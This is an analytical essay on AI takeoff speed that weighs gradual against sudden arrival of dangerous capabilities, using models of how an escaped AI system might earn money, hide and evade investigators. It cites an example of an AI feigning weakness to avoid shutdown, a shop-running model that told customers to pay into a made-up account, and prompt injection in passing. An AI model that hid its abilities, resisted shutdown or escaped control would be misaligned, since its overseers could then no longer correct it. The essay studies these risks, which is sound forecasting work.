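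Yudkowsky also gives reasons why people might not notice partial versions even if they exist. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ is now 200, and it thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year, while its IQ doubles twice. Regulation can also make partial versions harder to notice, because a government may keep a useful but imperfect technology off the market. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car.

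In both cases the skill improves steadily, but evidence of it is missing from the economy. Christiano's rule is about what people can build. We need a further assumption to conclude that they will build the weaker version, use it and learn from it.

In a comment Alexander quotes, the writer Gwern also points out that language models' scores improved steadily while their abilities appeared at points nobody predicted. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, in bits per character, and lower is better. Gwern says nobody could have known from a score of 0.80 that a model would be useful, when 0.90 was largely useless and 0.95 was a laughable toy. Christiano was unimpressed, and also offered to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

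Alexander thinks the gradualists have the stronger case about AI research in particular. He suggests that as AI takes over more of the work, the human labour behind each breakthrough will fall towards zero, reaching a thousandth of an hour before it reaches nothing, so removing the last of it will change little. Yudkowsky might reply that no system can do two thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because there are probably laboratories where interns usefully do much of the work long before they can manage without a brilliant professor to solve some of the problems.

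### Chimpanzees and the missing sales department

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees gives gradualists the most trouble. In the debate with Christiano, the comparison also included rhesus monkeys. As Alexander summarises it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase had no dramatic result.

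Modern humans evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in about seven million years. That is long enough for many intermediate species, but it is only 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4% of its history is about a year. Alexander rightly calls the comparison very forced, but it shows how brief a transition can be relative to the history before it.

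Christiano admits that the case is awkward for him. He argues that evolution gradually made chimpanzees better at whatever helped them survive and reproduce, but didn't select them for making technology, doing science or passing on a culture. Small changes might therefore have made them far better at engineering. AI companies would have a reason to make such changes, because they are selecting for usefulness.

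Alexander compares evolution to a company that spends years designing better and better products but forgets to set up a sales department. When somebody sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This could only happen at a company that cared strangely little about profit. A normal company would have had a sales department from the beginning, even if it was a bad one.

AI Impacts draws the same conclusion about brains. It argues that someone selecting for the kind of success humans have should have been able to produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, since language let humans share their inventions.

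Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are useless for engineering because their abilities are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and evolution never trained any animal in those subjects. It selected early humans for making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could learn all those subjects. He partly accepts Christiano's point, agreeing that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality. But he thinks human evolution still shows that a fairly small change can unlock a huge range of abilities at once, regardless of who or what does the selecting.

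Alexander came away persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right for forecasts of AI's commercial value, but it is less clear for forecasts of danger. Christiano says that traits evolution selects for change smoothly while other traits can change extremely fast, and that features of human technology nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. AI companies are not trying to improve an AI's ability to survive after escaping, so by his account that ability could increase suddenly.

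The missing skill might arrive gradually because dangerous skills overlap with useful ones. A company that sells AI workers wants them to earn money, repair software and remember what happened last week, and each of these abilities would also help an escaped system. By contrast, the skills chimpanzees needed overlapped very little with engineering. The greater the overlap, the more safely one can infer from gradual progress in AI products that the danger will also grow gradually.

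### What gradualists expect to see

If gradualism is right, people will be using AI systems with bad versions of a lagging skill long before any system has a good one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a prediction of this kind about continual learning in December 2025.

Some early products with memory would probably keep a user's preferences but mix up last month's decisions with this month's. Others would be accurate but too expensive for most jobs, and others would work only if a person regularly checked what they had stored and deleted the mistakes. Customers would still buy them for work where errors were easy to fix, and each improvement would make them useful for a few more jobs. Criminals would use them too, and any escaped systems would last somewhat longer with each generation.

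*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, describes the same pattern in AI research. Early coding assistants speed the work up a little, later systems help more, and systems near human level do most of it. The essay contrasts this with a world in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, without the stages in between.

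The prediction is vague about the transition width, which is the time a skill takes to go from the first useful signs to the level that a danger requires. Yudkowsky complains that when gradualists say a mediocre version will come "before" a great one, they quietly assume it comes years before, when it could be days. In 2021, Christiano roughly estimated that when AI's output in a field matches that of people, its impact would take about a year to double. Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to imply a much shorter time. With a one-year doubling time, a skill with an eighth of the necessary effect would need three more years. If the doubling time were a month, it would need three months, and the good version would come out before most companies had decided whether to buy the early one.

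The clearest evidence against the gradualists would be a skill that many well-funded companies had worked on for years without useful results, and that then appeared in a single release, already cheap and reliable. A skill that nobody had been trying to build would be a much weaker test, because the gradualists never argued that such skills would arrive gradually.

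## The case that no skill is the last one

Gradualists and people who expect a sudden jump both assume that AI will at some point be one skill short of the full set. Other writers doubt this. They expect AI to stay uneven for a long time, so that fixing one weakness mostly reveals the next.

Project Vend, an experiment Toner describes in her October 2025 talk, shows this on a small scale. Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop for its employees, with control over the stock and prices. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Fixing that would still have left the shop missing payments, because Claude sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. With both problems fixed, Claude would still have hesitated over profitable sales, as it did when it said it would consider an offer of $100 for $15 worth of drinks.

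Escaped AI systems might follow the same pattern. Suppose memory becomes good enough in 2035 for an escaped system to last three weeks instead of a few hours. Then an investigator posing as a customer tricks it into revealing where it is running. Earlier systems had not survived long enough for anyone to discover that they were gullible. A later system may learn to spot such tricks and then fail at something else.

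### Why some skills stay behind

Toner gives four reasons why some AI skills could lag for a long time. She is arguing against the common expectation that companies will soon be able to buy "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does. She is also arguing against the common view that once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. She allows that both views may be right.

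The first is that some work is hard to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A computer can check a maths answer or run a program in seconds, so a model can practise on a vast number of problems, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Toner's everyday example is planning a child's summer from a mixture of camps, reviews and friends' plans, which isn't intellectually demanding but is very hard to score. Better reinforcement learning therefore helps the checkable skills most, and the gap between them and other skills widens unless what a model learns from maths carries over.

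Some work also depends on knowledge that nobody can easily put into a prompt, whereas a programmer can paste in a whole codebase. One of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown manages their research centre's finances through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance. She has to know whom to ask for an exception, and to stay on good terms with them. An AI system built to do this at Georgetown would probably be useless elsewhere. This is partly the memory problem again, since a system that could learn on the job might pick these things up as she did.

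Opponents are another difficulty. An army's enemies will try to trip up its AI systems, and so will some of the strangers who write to a company's customer service, whereas nobody is trying to trip up a system that helps a scientist with research. One method is prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material the AI will read. Toner says models are getting somewhat harder to fool, but people who put in the effort can still do it. Because attackers adapt, a system can improve every year and still not be good enough.

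Finally, some work is physical or rests on relationships. Robots can already mix certain materials and measure their properties without help. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones. She doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him well over a video call, even though many definitions count a remote adviser's job as purely mental work. A model that chats well with one person may also be bad at running a meeting of people who want different things.

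None of this makes a skill impossible for AI, and Toner doesn't claim that it does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which presents an economic model of physical work, finds that when computing power is limited, people can keep some of the work merely because automating it is very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, high expense is not enough, and the model gives people a lasting role only by assuming that some essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate. Toner's reasons fall well short of that assumption, so they support a long delay much better than a permanent one.

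### New gaps after each advance

Mollick draws a similar conclusion from AI's progress so far, writing in One Useful Thing that every sudden advance "leaves yet more edges in which humans are needed". When AI learned to make good slides, consultants still had to get people to agree and work out the unwritten rules of a client's office. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Patel's remark that researchers keep solving the problems they thought were all that stood in the way of AGI and still don't have it.

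Some of the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Mollick mentions drug development, where clinical trials need real patients and regulators need time. Suppose finding a promising drug takes two years, and testing and approval take eight. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the whole process shrinks from ten years to 8.2, and even an instant search would save only about ten more weeks. But these delays do little to restrain somebody making a poison, who needs no trial or approval.

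Economists have studied how much a few remaining human tasks can slow everything else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the final bottleneck, which would prevent runaway growth even if AI did 99% of the work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research slows if AI gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do but learns to do too few new ones. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The time it takes to close each new gap therefore matters a great deal.

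Mollick's observation can't settle this because it would be true even if the final gap were about to close. Until AI can do everything a job requires, every advance will leave something for people to do. Better evidence would be a finding that the new gaps are as hard to close as the old ones were. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that abilities missing from one generation of models have appeared in the next, and recommends retesting every supposed limit on each new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects continued progress through 2030 but considers it substantially uncertain whether current shortcomings will be resolved.

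Toner thinks lasting unevenness is compatible with severe disruption in the near future, and with AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things. She compares the change to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature is sure to even out in the end but there can be violent swirls along the way. She thinks AI forecasters should pay more attention to which skills arrive first and how much time separates them. She also wants work on AI for safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence to begin now, so that those skills don't lag.

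### A jagged frontier that outgrows people

AI's abilities could stay uneven forever and still leave people with nothing to add. AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, yet still run one better than any person. Tomas Pueyo illustrates this with a drawing in which a fixed blue circle represents human ability. AI starts as a small, irregular pink blob inside the circle. As it grows, some of its spikes cross the edge, and eventually it covers the circle and extends far beyond it. Its outline is still just as jagged, but even the hollows are now outside the circle.

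AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends the same idea against the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It calls this objection a quibble, like dismissing machines larger than people because "largeness" is ill-defined. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that the drawing also implies the sudden jump that the argument from uneven skills predicts.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist, answered Pueyo by drawing AI as a star whose spikes grow longer while the hollows between them barely move, so that parts of the circle representing human ability stay uncovered however good AI gets at its best skills. He then redrew human ability as a star too, because people also have weak spots, such as arithmetic and probability. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that the hollows might never fill, but that AI's star might also grow to cover the human one, since human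 brains hardly change while developers improve AI every few months. It predicts that this would take years or decades, if it happens at all.

The two drawings disagree about whether AI's worst skills improve along with its best ones, which people can measure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do it. They score a model on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average. (About one person in six is more than one standard deviation below average.) Their jaggedness index is the spread of these scores, which for two tasks is half the gap between them. They work through an example with two of Google's models:

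| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The weak skill improved by about one and a half standard deviations, the kind of rise Pueyo's drawing requires. The strong one improved by only 0.3, so the profile also became smoother. But the mathematics test has only 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers. A perfect result would have scored only 2.5, so the test could not measure how much the strong skill had grown. The index also caps scores at 3, which hides the very large leads that matter most for overshoot.

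The puzzles in the visual test also have definite answers, so this is the kind of gap Toner would expect to close, and it provides little evidence about business strategy. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration, and they believe the frontier will probably remain jagged. They acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI could instead teach itself whatever it lacked.

### Danger without every human skill

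Pueyo's AI has to cover the whole circle of skills before people have nothing to add. But a catastrophe needs only one dangerous combination of skills, and AI could complete that set while still lacking many others. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this when they say that an AI capable of sophisticated cyberwarfare, for example, could arrive before or after AGI.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* goes further and predicts that, if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. A malicious expert who wants help with a biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, but the model doesn't need to be able to run a shop, because the expert can supply the skills it lacks. Transformer accepts, however, that losing control of AI depends on AGI.

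*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on an online forum, argues that humanity could lose control to AI agents that are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy. These agents would have to predict what people will do, persuade and organise them, and gather resources over years while adjusting their plans. They would not need to be good at turning a Rubik's Cube, because they could pay somebody to do it. A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop with little money would not achieve much, even with good strategy. The essay's standard already excludes that agent because it requires the resources to act as well as strategic skill, which also makes the standard harder to reach.

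Toner's four reasons therefore offer very unequal protection. An escaped system doesn't have to plan a child's summer or understand Georgetown's finance websites, and it can hire people for much of the physical work. But the people hunting it will adapt to what it does, and a plan that takes years is hard to practise and score. Continued weakness in those two respects could prevent an AI takeover, but people may feel safer than they are if AI stays weak only at planning summer camps and handling paperwork.

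Morris and colleagues also see unevenness as both a protection and a danger. A very uneven system may need people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape human control than a more even one. But it might also be brilliant at coding and lack the common sense to foresee the damage it could do. Because complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field, they recommend tracking a model's weakest skills as well as its strongest.

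### A series of partial jumps

If new weaknesses keep turning up, AI should advance in repeated jumps, none of them decisive. Escaped systems might stay free for a few hours at first, then three weeks once their memory improves, then six months once they are harder to trick. Each jump could far exceed the earlier trend, but people would catch each generation and learn from it before the next appeared. In ordinary work, AI would suddenly take over one group of tasks after another, and people would keep finding jobs in what remained.

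This forecast holds only if the weaknesses take effect at different stages. If escaped systems needed both good memory and resistance to tricks to last more than a few hours, fixing memory alone would change nothing, and the whole danger would arrive with the second fix. In any finite set of necessary skills, one has to come last. Suppose AI can earn money in 2027 and remember well enough in 2035, but cannot resist tricks until 2040. Its ability to earn would then have improved for 13 years instead of eight, so the additional weakness would have delayed the jump in danger and made it larger.

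A decisive jump is impossible only if each later fix adds just a little, or if new weaknesses appear as fast as developers remove the old ones. Human opponents are the most likely source of endless new weaknesses, since they can keep inventing tricks, at least until the AI becomes better at seeing through tricks than people are at inventing them.

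## The arithmetic of a lagging skill

According to the argument from uneven skills, the first AI system with every skill in a dangerous combination will be far above human level at many of those skills and will arrive suddenly. Overshoot measures how far above human level the system is, and transition width measures how suddenly it arrives. A large overshoot does not imply a narrow transition, because the two depend on different things.

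### Overshoot and transition width

A small model shows the difference. It is made up purely for illustration, comes from no published forecast, and uses invented numbers.

An escaped AI system needs to be good enough at earning money, hiding and remembering. Its earning and hiding double every four months, and they reach the required level 24 months before its memory does. Those 24 months contain six doublings, so earning and hiding end up at 64 times the required level:

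overshoot = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time of the strong skills) = 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 64

The transition width depends on how fast memory itself improves. If memory first becomes useful at a tenth of the required level, it has to grow tenfold from there, which takes about 3.3 doublings:

transition width = 3.3 × doubling time of the lagging skill

In the table below, the strong skills always double every four months.

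| Lag | Doubling time of memory | Overshoot | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times | 13 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 times | 3.3 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 64 times | 13 months |
| 24 months | 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

In the third row, people would have over a year of experience with systems whose memory was poor but useful. But when memory stood at a tenth of the required level, those systems' earning and hiding skills would already be at 6.4 times their required levels. In the fourth row, those skills would be at 36 times the required levels, and people would have only about three months to learn anything.

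It is hard to say what "64 times" means in practice. If the skill is completing long tasks and the requirement is a one-hour task, the system can complete tasks that take 64 hours, or eight working days. But a system that already adds numbers without mistakes cannot become 64 times more accurate. The formula also gives absurd results for long lags, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far. For example, eight years of doubling every four months would make a skill about 17 million times as strong.

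The width of the transition depends heavily on when a partial skill becomes useful. If memory is useless until it reaches half the required level, the transition takes only one doubling. If it is already useful at a hundredth of that level, the transition takes 6.6 doublings. Gradualists and their opponents disagree about where usefulness begins at least as much as they disagree about the speed of progress.

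Outsiders may also see a sudden jump in a skill that the developer has watched improve steadily. If memory doubles every month and a company releases a new model every six months, each release has 64 times the memory of the one before. One model could be at a fiftieth of the required level and the next slightly above it. An employee who tested the unreleased versions every month would have seen five stages in between.

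### Three ways for skills to combine

How much harm a system can do during the transition depends on how its skills combine. Suppose the required level is 10 and the other skills are already at 100.

If memory is a gate, the system achieves nothing while memory is below 10, and everything its other skills allow once memory reaches 10. If memory is a limiting factor, the system's overall score equals its lowest skill score. Partial substitution falls between these two cases, with strong skills making up for some but not all of a weakness. The harmonic mean is a simple formula for this. For two scores, it is 2 divided by the sum of 1/(first score) and 1/(second score).

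| Memory | Whole, if memory is a gate | Whole, if memory is a limiting factor | Whole, with partial substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raising memory from 9 to 10 takes the overall score from 0 to 100 under the gate rule, but adds only about one point under either of the other rules.

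Overshoot also matters far more with a gate. If the other skills were at 10,000 instead of 100, the jump at the gate would be a hundred times larger. With a limiting factor, the overall score would still be 10. With partial substitution, it would rise only from 18 to 20, because the harmonic mean of two scores can never be more than twice the lower one. In either of these cases, the first complete system would still be superhuman at earning and hiding, as the argument predicts, but it would get almost no benefit from those skills being so high until its memory improved further.

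A breakthrough in one skill can also add little to a system's overall ability if another skill is nearly as weak. If the skills stand at 1, 3 and 100 and the first rises to 100, overall ability rises only to 3, because the second skill now limits it. People who expect one weakness after another have something like this in mind. Overall ability can reach 100 in a single step only if every other skill is already at 100.

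Economists have a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution, in which a number called ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace another. A ρ of 1 gives the ordinary average, −1 gives the harmonic mean, and more negative values bring the result closer to the minimum. Tom Davidson's forecasting model applies this formula to AI research, where labour and capital such as computer chips can partly replace each other. Astral Codex Ten reports that he set ρ at −0.5, which in the table above would give 23 instead of the harmonic mean's 18 when memory is at 10. An estimate for labour and capital may be a poor guide to the skills of an escaped AI, but it suggests that some important bottlenecks are far from being gates.

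### Using a weak skill thirty times

If a plan relies on a skill many times, that skill can act almost like a gate even when it improves smoothly. Suppose an escaped system must recall something correctly 30 times, and a single mistake ruins the plan. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p^30.

| Success per use | Success of the whole plan |
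|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A system that remembers correctly 80% of the time would complete about one plan in 800. At 99%, it would complete about three in four.

The speed of this change again depends on how the skill improves. If the success rate per use starts at 80% and rises by one percentage point a month, the plan's chance of success stays below 5% for ten months, then later rises from 21% to 74% in four months. Perhaps more realistically, the failure rate might start at 20% and halve every four months. The plan's chance of success then takes about a year and a half to rise from 10% to 90%.

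If the failure rate halves at a steady pace, a longer plan delays the change but does not make it more sudden. A plan with 300 uses of the skill needs a failure rate about ten times lower than a plan with 30, so it becomes feasible about 13 months later. But its chance of success still takes about a year and a half to rise from 10% to 90%. A long chain of steps therefore cannot produce a very quick transition unless the underlying skill is also improving quickly.

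The same arithmetic works in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls below some level s:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. The second model scores only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps. Progress on such a test may therefore seem to have stalled even as the length of task a model can complete grows tenfold.

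### Whether failures are independent

The p^30 formula requires a constant success rate, independent attempts and no chance to recover from a mistake. None of these conditions quite holds for AI systems.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem and lasted much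 longer. The best of those tested in 2025, GPT-5, could do over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Other evidence comes from METR's tests, which compare an AI's success on tasks with the time people need for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that the results fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, a system with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

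If the failure rate is constant, the tasks a system completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

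In a later article, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, suppose a system gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half. It succeeds on an average of about 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks, whereas a constant failure rate across all tasks would give 26% (51% squared) at twenty steps. The failure rate appears to fall only because the system has already failed most of the hard tasks in the first ten steps.

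Running the same task repeatedly provides better evidence. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models on an older set of tasks. On a newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao notes that the assumptions behind both results cannot be verified from the data.

Zhao also cites a simpler finding that matters more for the 30-use plan. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. With an average success rate of 90% per use, only 4% of plans succeed if every use carries a separate 10% risk of failure, but 90% succeed if the skill always works in nine plans out of ten and always fails in the tenth. The p^30 table therefore exaggerates the protection that an unreliable skill gives if the system's mistakes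 are concentrated in a few plans.

Success can also drop suddenly as tasks get longer. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the chance of success fell by a roughly constant proportion per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, it followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing.

### Retries and error correction

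A system that notices a mistake in time can try again. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and the system gets one retry per use, both attempts fail in 4% of uses. Its chance of completing the 30-use plan then rises from 0.1% to 29%. With two retries per use, it rises to 79%.

Retrying works only if the system recognises the failure, the failure does no lasting damage, and the second attempt has a fresh chance of success. A system that looks up the wrong account number can look again, but it can't take back telling an investigator where it is running. Retrying also doesn't help if the system fails a task every time because it misunderstands something.

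Voting can help when a system can't tell which of its answers is wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves. With one mistake in every 100,000 moves, the chance of a perfect solution would be about 0.003%. The researchers split the work so that each step was a separate small problem, asked the language model for several answers to each one, and accepted an answer once it had enough votes. The system made no mistakes. Most steps needed only the first few answers, though some took notably more.

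This puzzle is unusually favourable because it divides neatly into steps and nobody is interfering. Hiding from investigators is much harder to divide into steps. But the result shows that a long task does not always require an extremely reliable model, since good organisation can make the overall process reliable.

Retries make a mediocre skill less of a handicap, so less capable systems can do useful work, as gradualists expect. They also bring the danger forward. Without retries, the 30-use plan needs 99% reliability on each use for a 74% chance of success, but with one retry per use, 90% is enough. If the failure rate halves every four months, the system reaches 90% about 13 months before it reaches 99%.

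But they do not necessarily make the transition slower. When the chance that one attempt fails is halved, the chance that two attempts both fail drops to a quarter of what it was. With one retry, the plan's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% in about nine months instead of a year and a half. A skill that people can see improving gradually may therefore become dangerous sooner and more quickly once someone adds a good way to catch mistakes.

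### The image generator that learned colour last

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment in which a lagging skill held back a combination of skills. The researchers trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple shapes. Each was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered only four of the eight possible combinations. The researchers then asked the models for the others, including a small blue triangle, which differed in at least two ways from every training image.

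The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but for a long time it kept drawing things in red, the more common colour. It began to use blue for the easier new combinations at around the twentieth pass, and for the small triangle at around the fortieth. The ability to draw a small blue triangle seemed to appear suddenly, though the model had been good at two of its three properties, size and shape, for most of the training.

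Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right. In an invented example, shape and size are each right 95% of the time and colour 10% of the time, so the product is 9% and the average is 67%. When colour improves to 90%, the product rises to 81% and the average to only 93%. In the experiment too, adding the three scores instead of multiplying them made progress look smooth.

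They also worked out a toy formula. If a task needs n separate abilities, and each has a probability p of being learned in any one time step, the chance of having them all after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p at 10%, a single ability is more likely than not to have been learned after 7 steps. Ten abilities need 26 steps to reach the same odds, and a hundred need 48. Going from ten to a hundred adds only 22 steps, so a long list of necessary abilities may delay a danger less than one might expect. This assumes that every ability is equally easy to learn. If one were much harder than the rest, the date would depend almost entirely on that one.

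The experiment is good evidence that smooth progress on separate skills can produce a sharp gain on tasks that combine them, but it is weak evidence about large AI systems, as Okawa and colleagues warn. They compare their models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to form hypotheses about people. A further test with photographs of faces showed some of the same patterns, but not all.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

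Multiplying the scores was partly a choice, since a small red triangle could reasonably earn partial credit when the target is a small blue one. A larger dispute about language models also concerned how to score partly correct answers.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion.

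*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps came from how researchers scored the models. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text such as a digit. If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly p^5, where p is the success rate per token. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, accuracy rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

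They tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They then made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to have emergent abilities by scoring them the same way.

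Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and later researchers found some that remain when the scoring changes. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), used scores that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. On two sets of exam questions, performance still turned sharply upwards once the models predicted text well enough. Berti and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to mark arithmetic by counting wrong tokens. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

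An experiment by a different Zhao and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had failed. As size increased, the proportion that had learned it rose smoothly, but each model's own result was still more or less all-or-nothing. A company that can afford only one large training run could therefore see a sudden jump from one model to the next, even though the odds of success had been rising gradually.

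Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp transitions. This fits the idea that averaging over many models can hide a jump in one family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

People don't always get to choose how a dangerous combination of capabilities is scored. A safe with a five-digit code stays shut if only four digits are right. If an escaped system needs 30 correct memories in a row, and p is its chance of getting each one right, then p^30 is the right measure of its chances, even if that makes the change look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still reassuring in one way, because anyone who knows which steps the plan involves can measure the success rate of a single step and calculate roughly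 when the whole plan will start to work.

### When steady progress is steep

Fast progress can leave people little time to react even if it is continuous. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on Davidson's model, Scott Alexander compares such progress to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but nobody would want to ski down.

Davidson modeled how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His central estimate in 2023 was about three years. He put the chance that it would take less than one year at about 15%, even if progress had no sudden breaks.

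The estimate depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much. Closing that gap takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. If the gap is only a hundredfold, which Davidson considers possible, hundredfold annual growth closes it in one year.

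Uneven skills make a short transition of this kind less likely. An AI that is far better at some jobs than others may use its strengths to reach the first 20% early, then take a long time to do the rest. Davidson gives this as a main reason the change could last more than five years. The same lag would make the eventual overshoot larger, so many years of partial automation could precede a first complete system that is very superhuman.

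The two numbers may still affect each other if AI research is one of the strong skills. A system that is excellent at designing and testing models could help its developers fix its memory, so a large overshoot in research would shorten memory's doubling time. In Davidson's simulations, AI's own contribution to research made the move from 20% to 100% about two and a half times faster. A similar speed-up would cut the 13-month transition in the first example to about five months. The gain would be smaller if the developers had to wait for long training runs or new chips, which better research skills cannot fully replace.

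## How weak AI skills have caught up in practice

How much warning a lagging skill gives depends on how it improves once it starts to catch up, which invented numbers can't show. Several AI skills that once lagged badly have caught up or begun to, and researchers measured some of them as they improved.

### Reasoning models in 2024

GPT-4 was bad at working through unfamiliar problems and GPT-5 was much better, but their two scores for on-the-spot reasoning can't show whether the skill improved gradually or suddenly. The most important model released between them was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. It was an early "reasoning model", which writes out a long series of intermediate thoughts before it answers.

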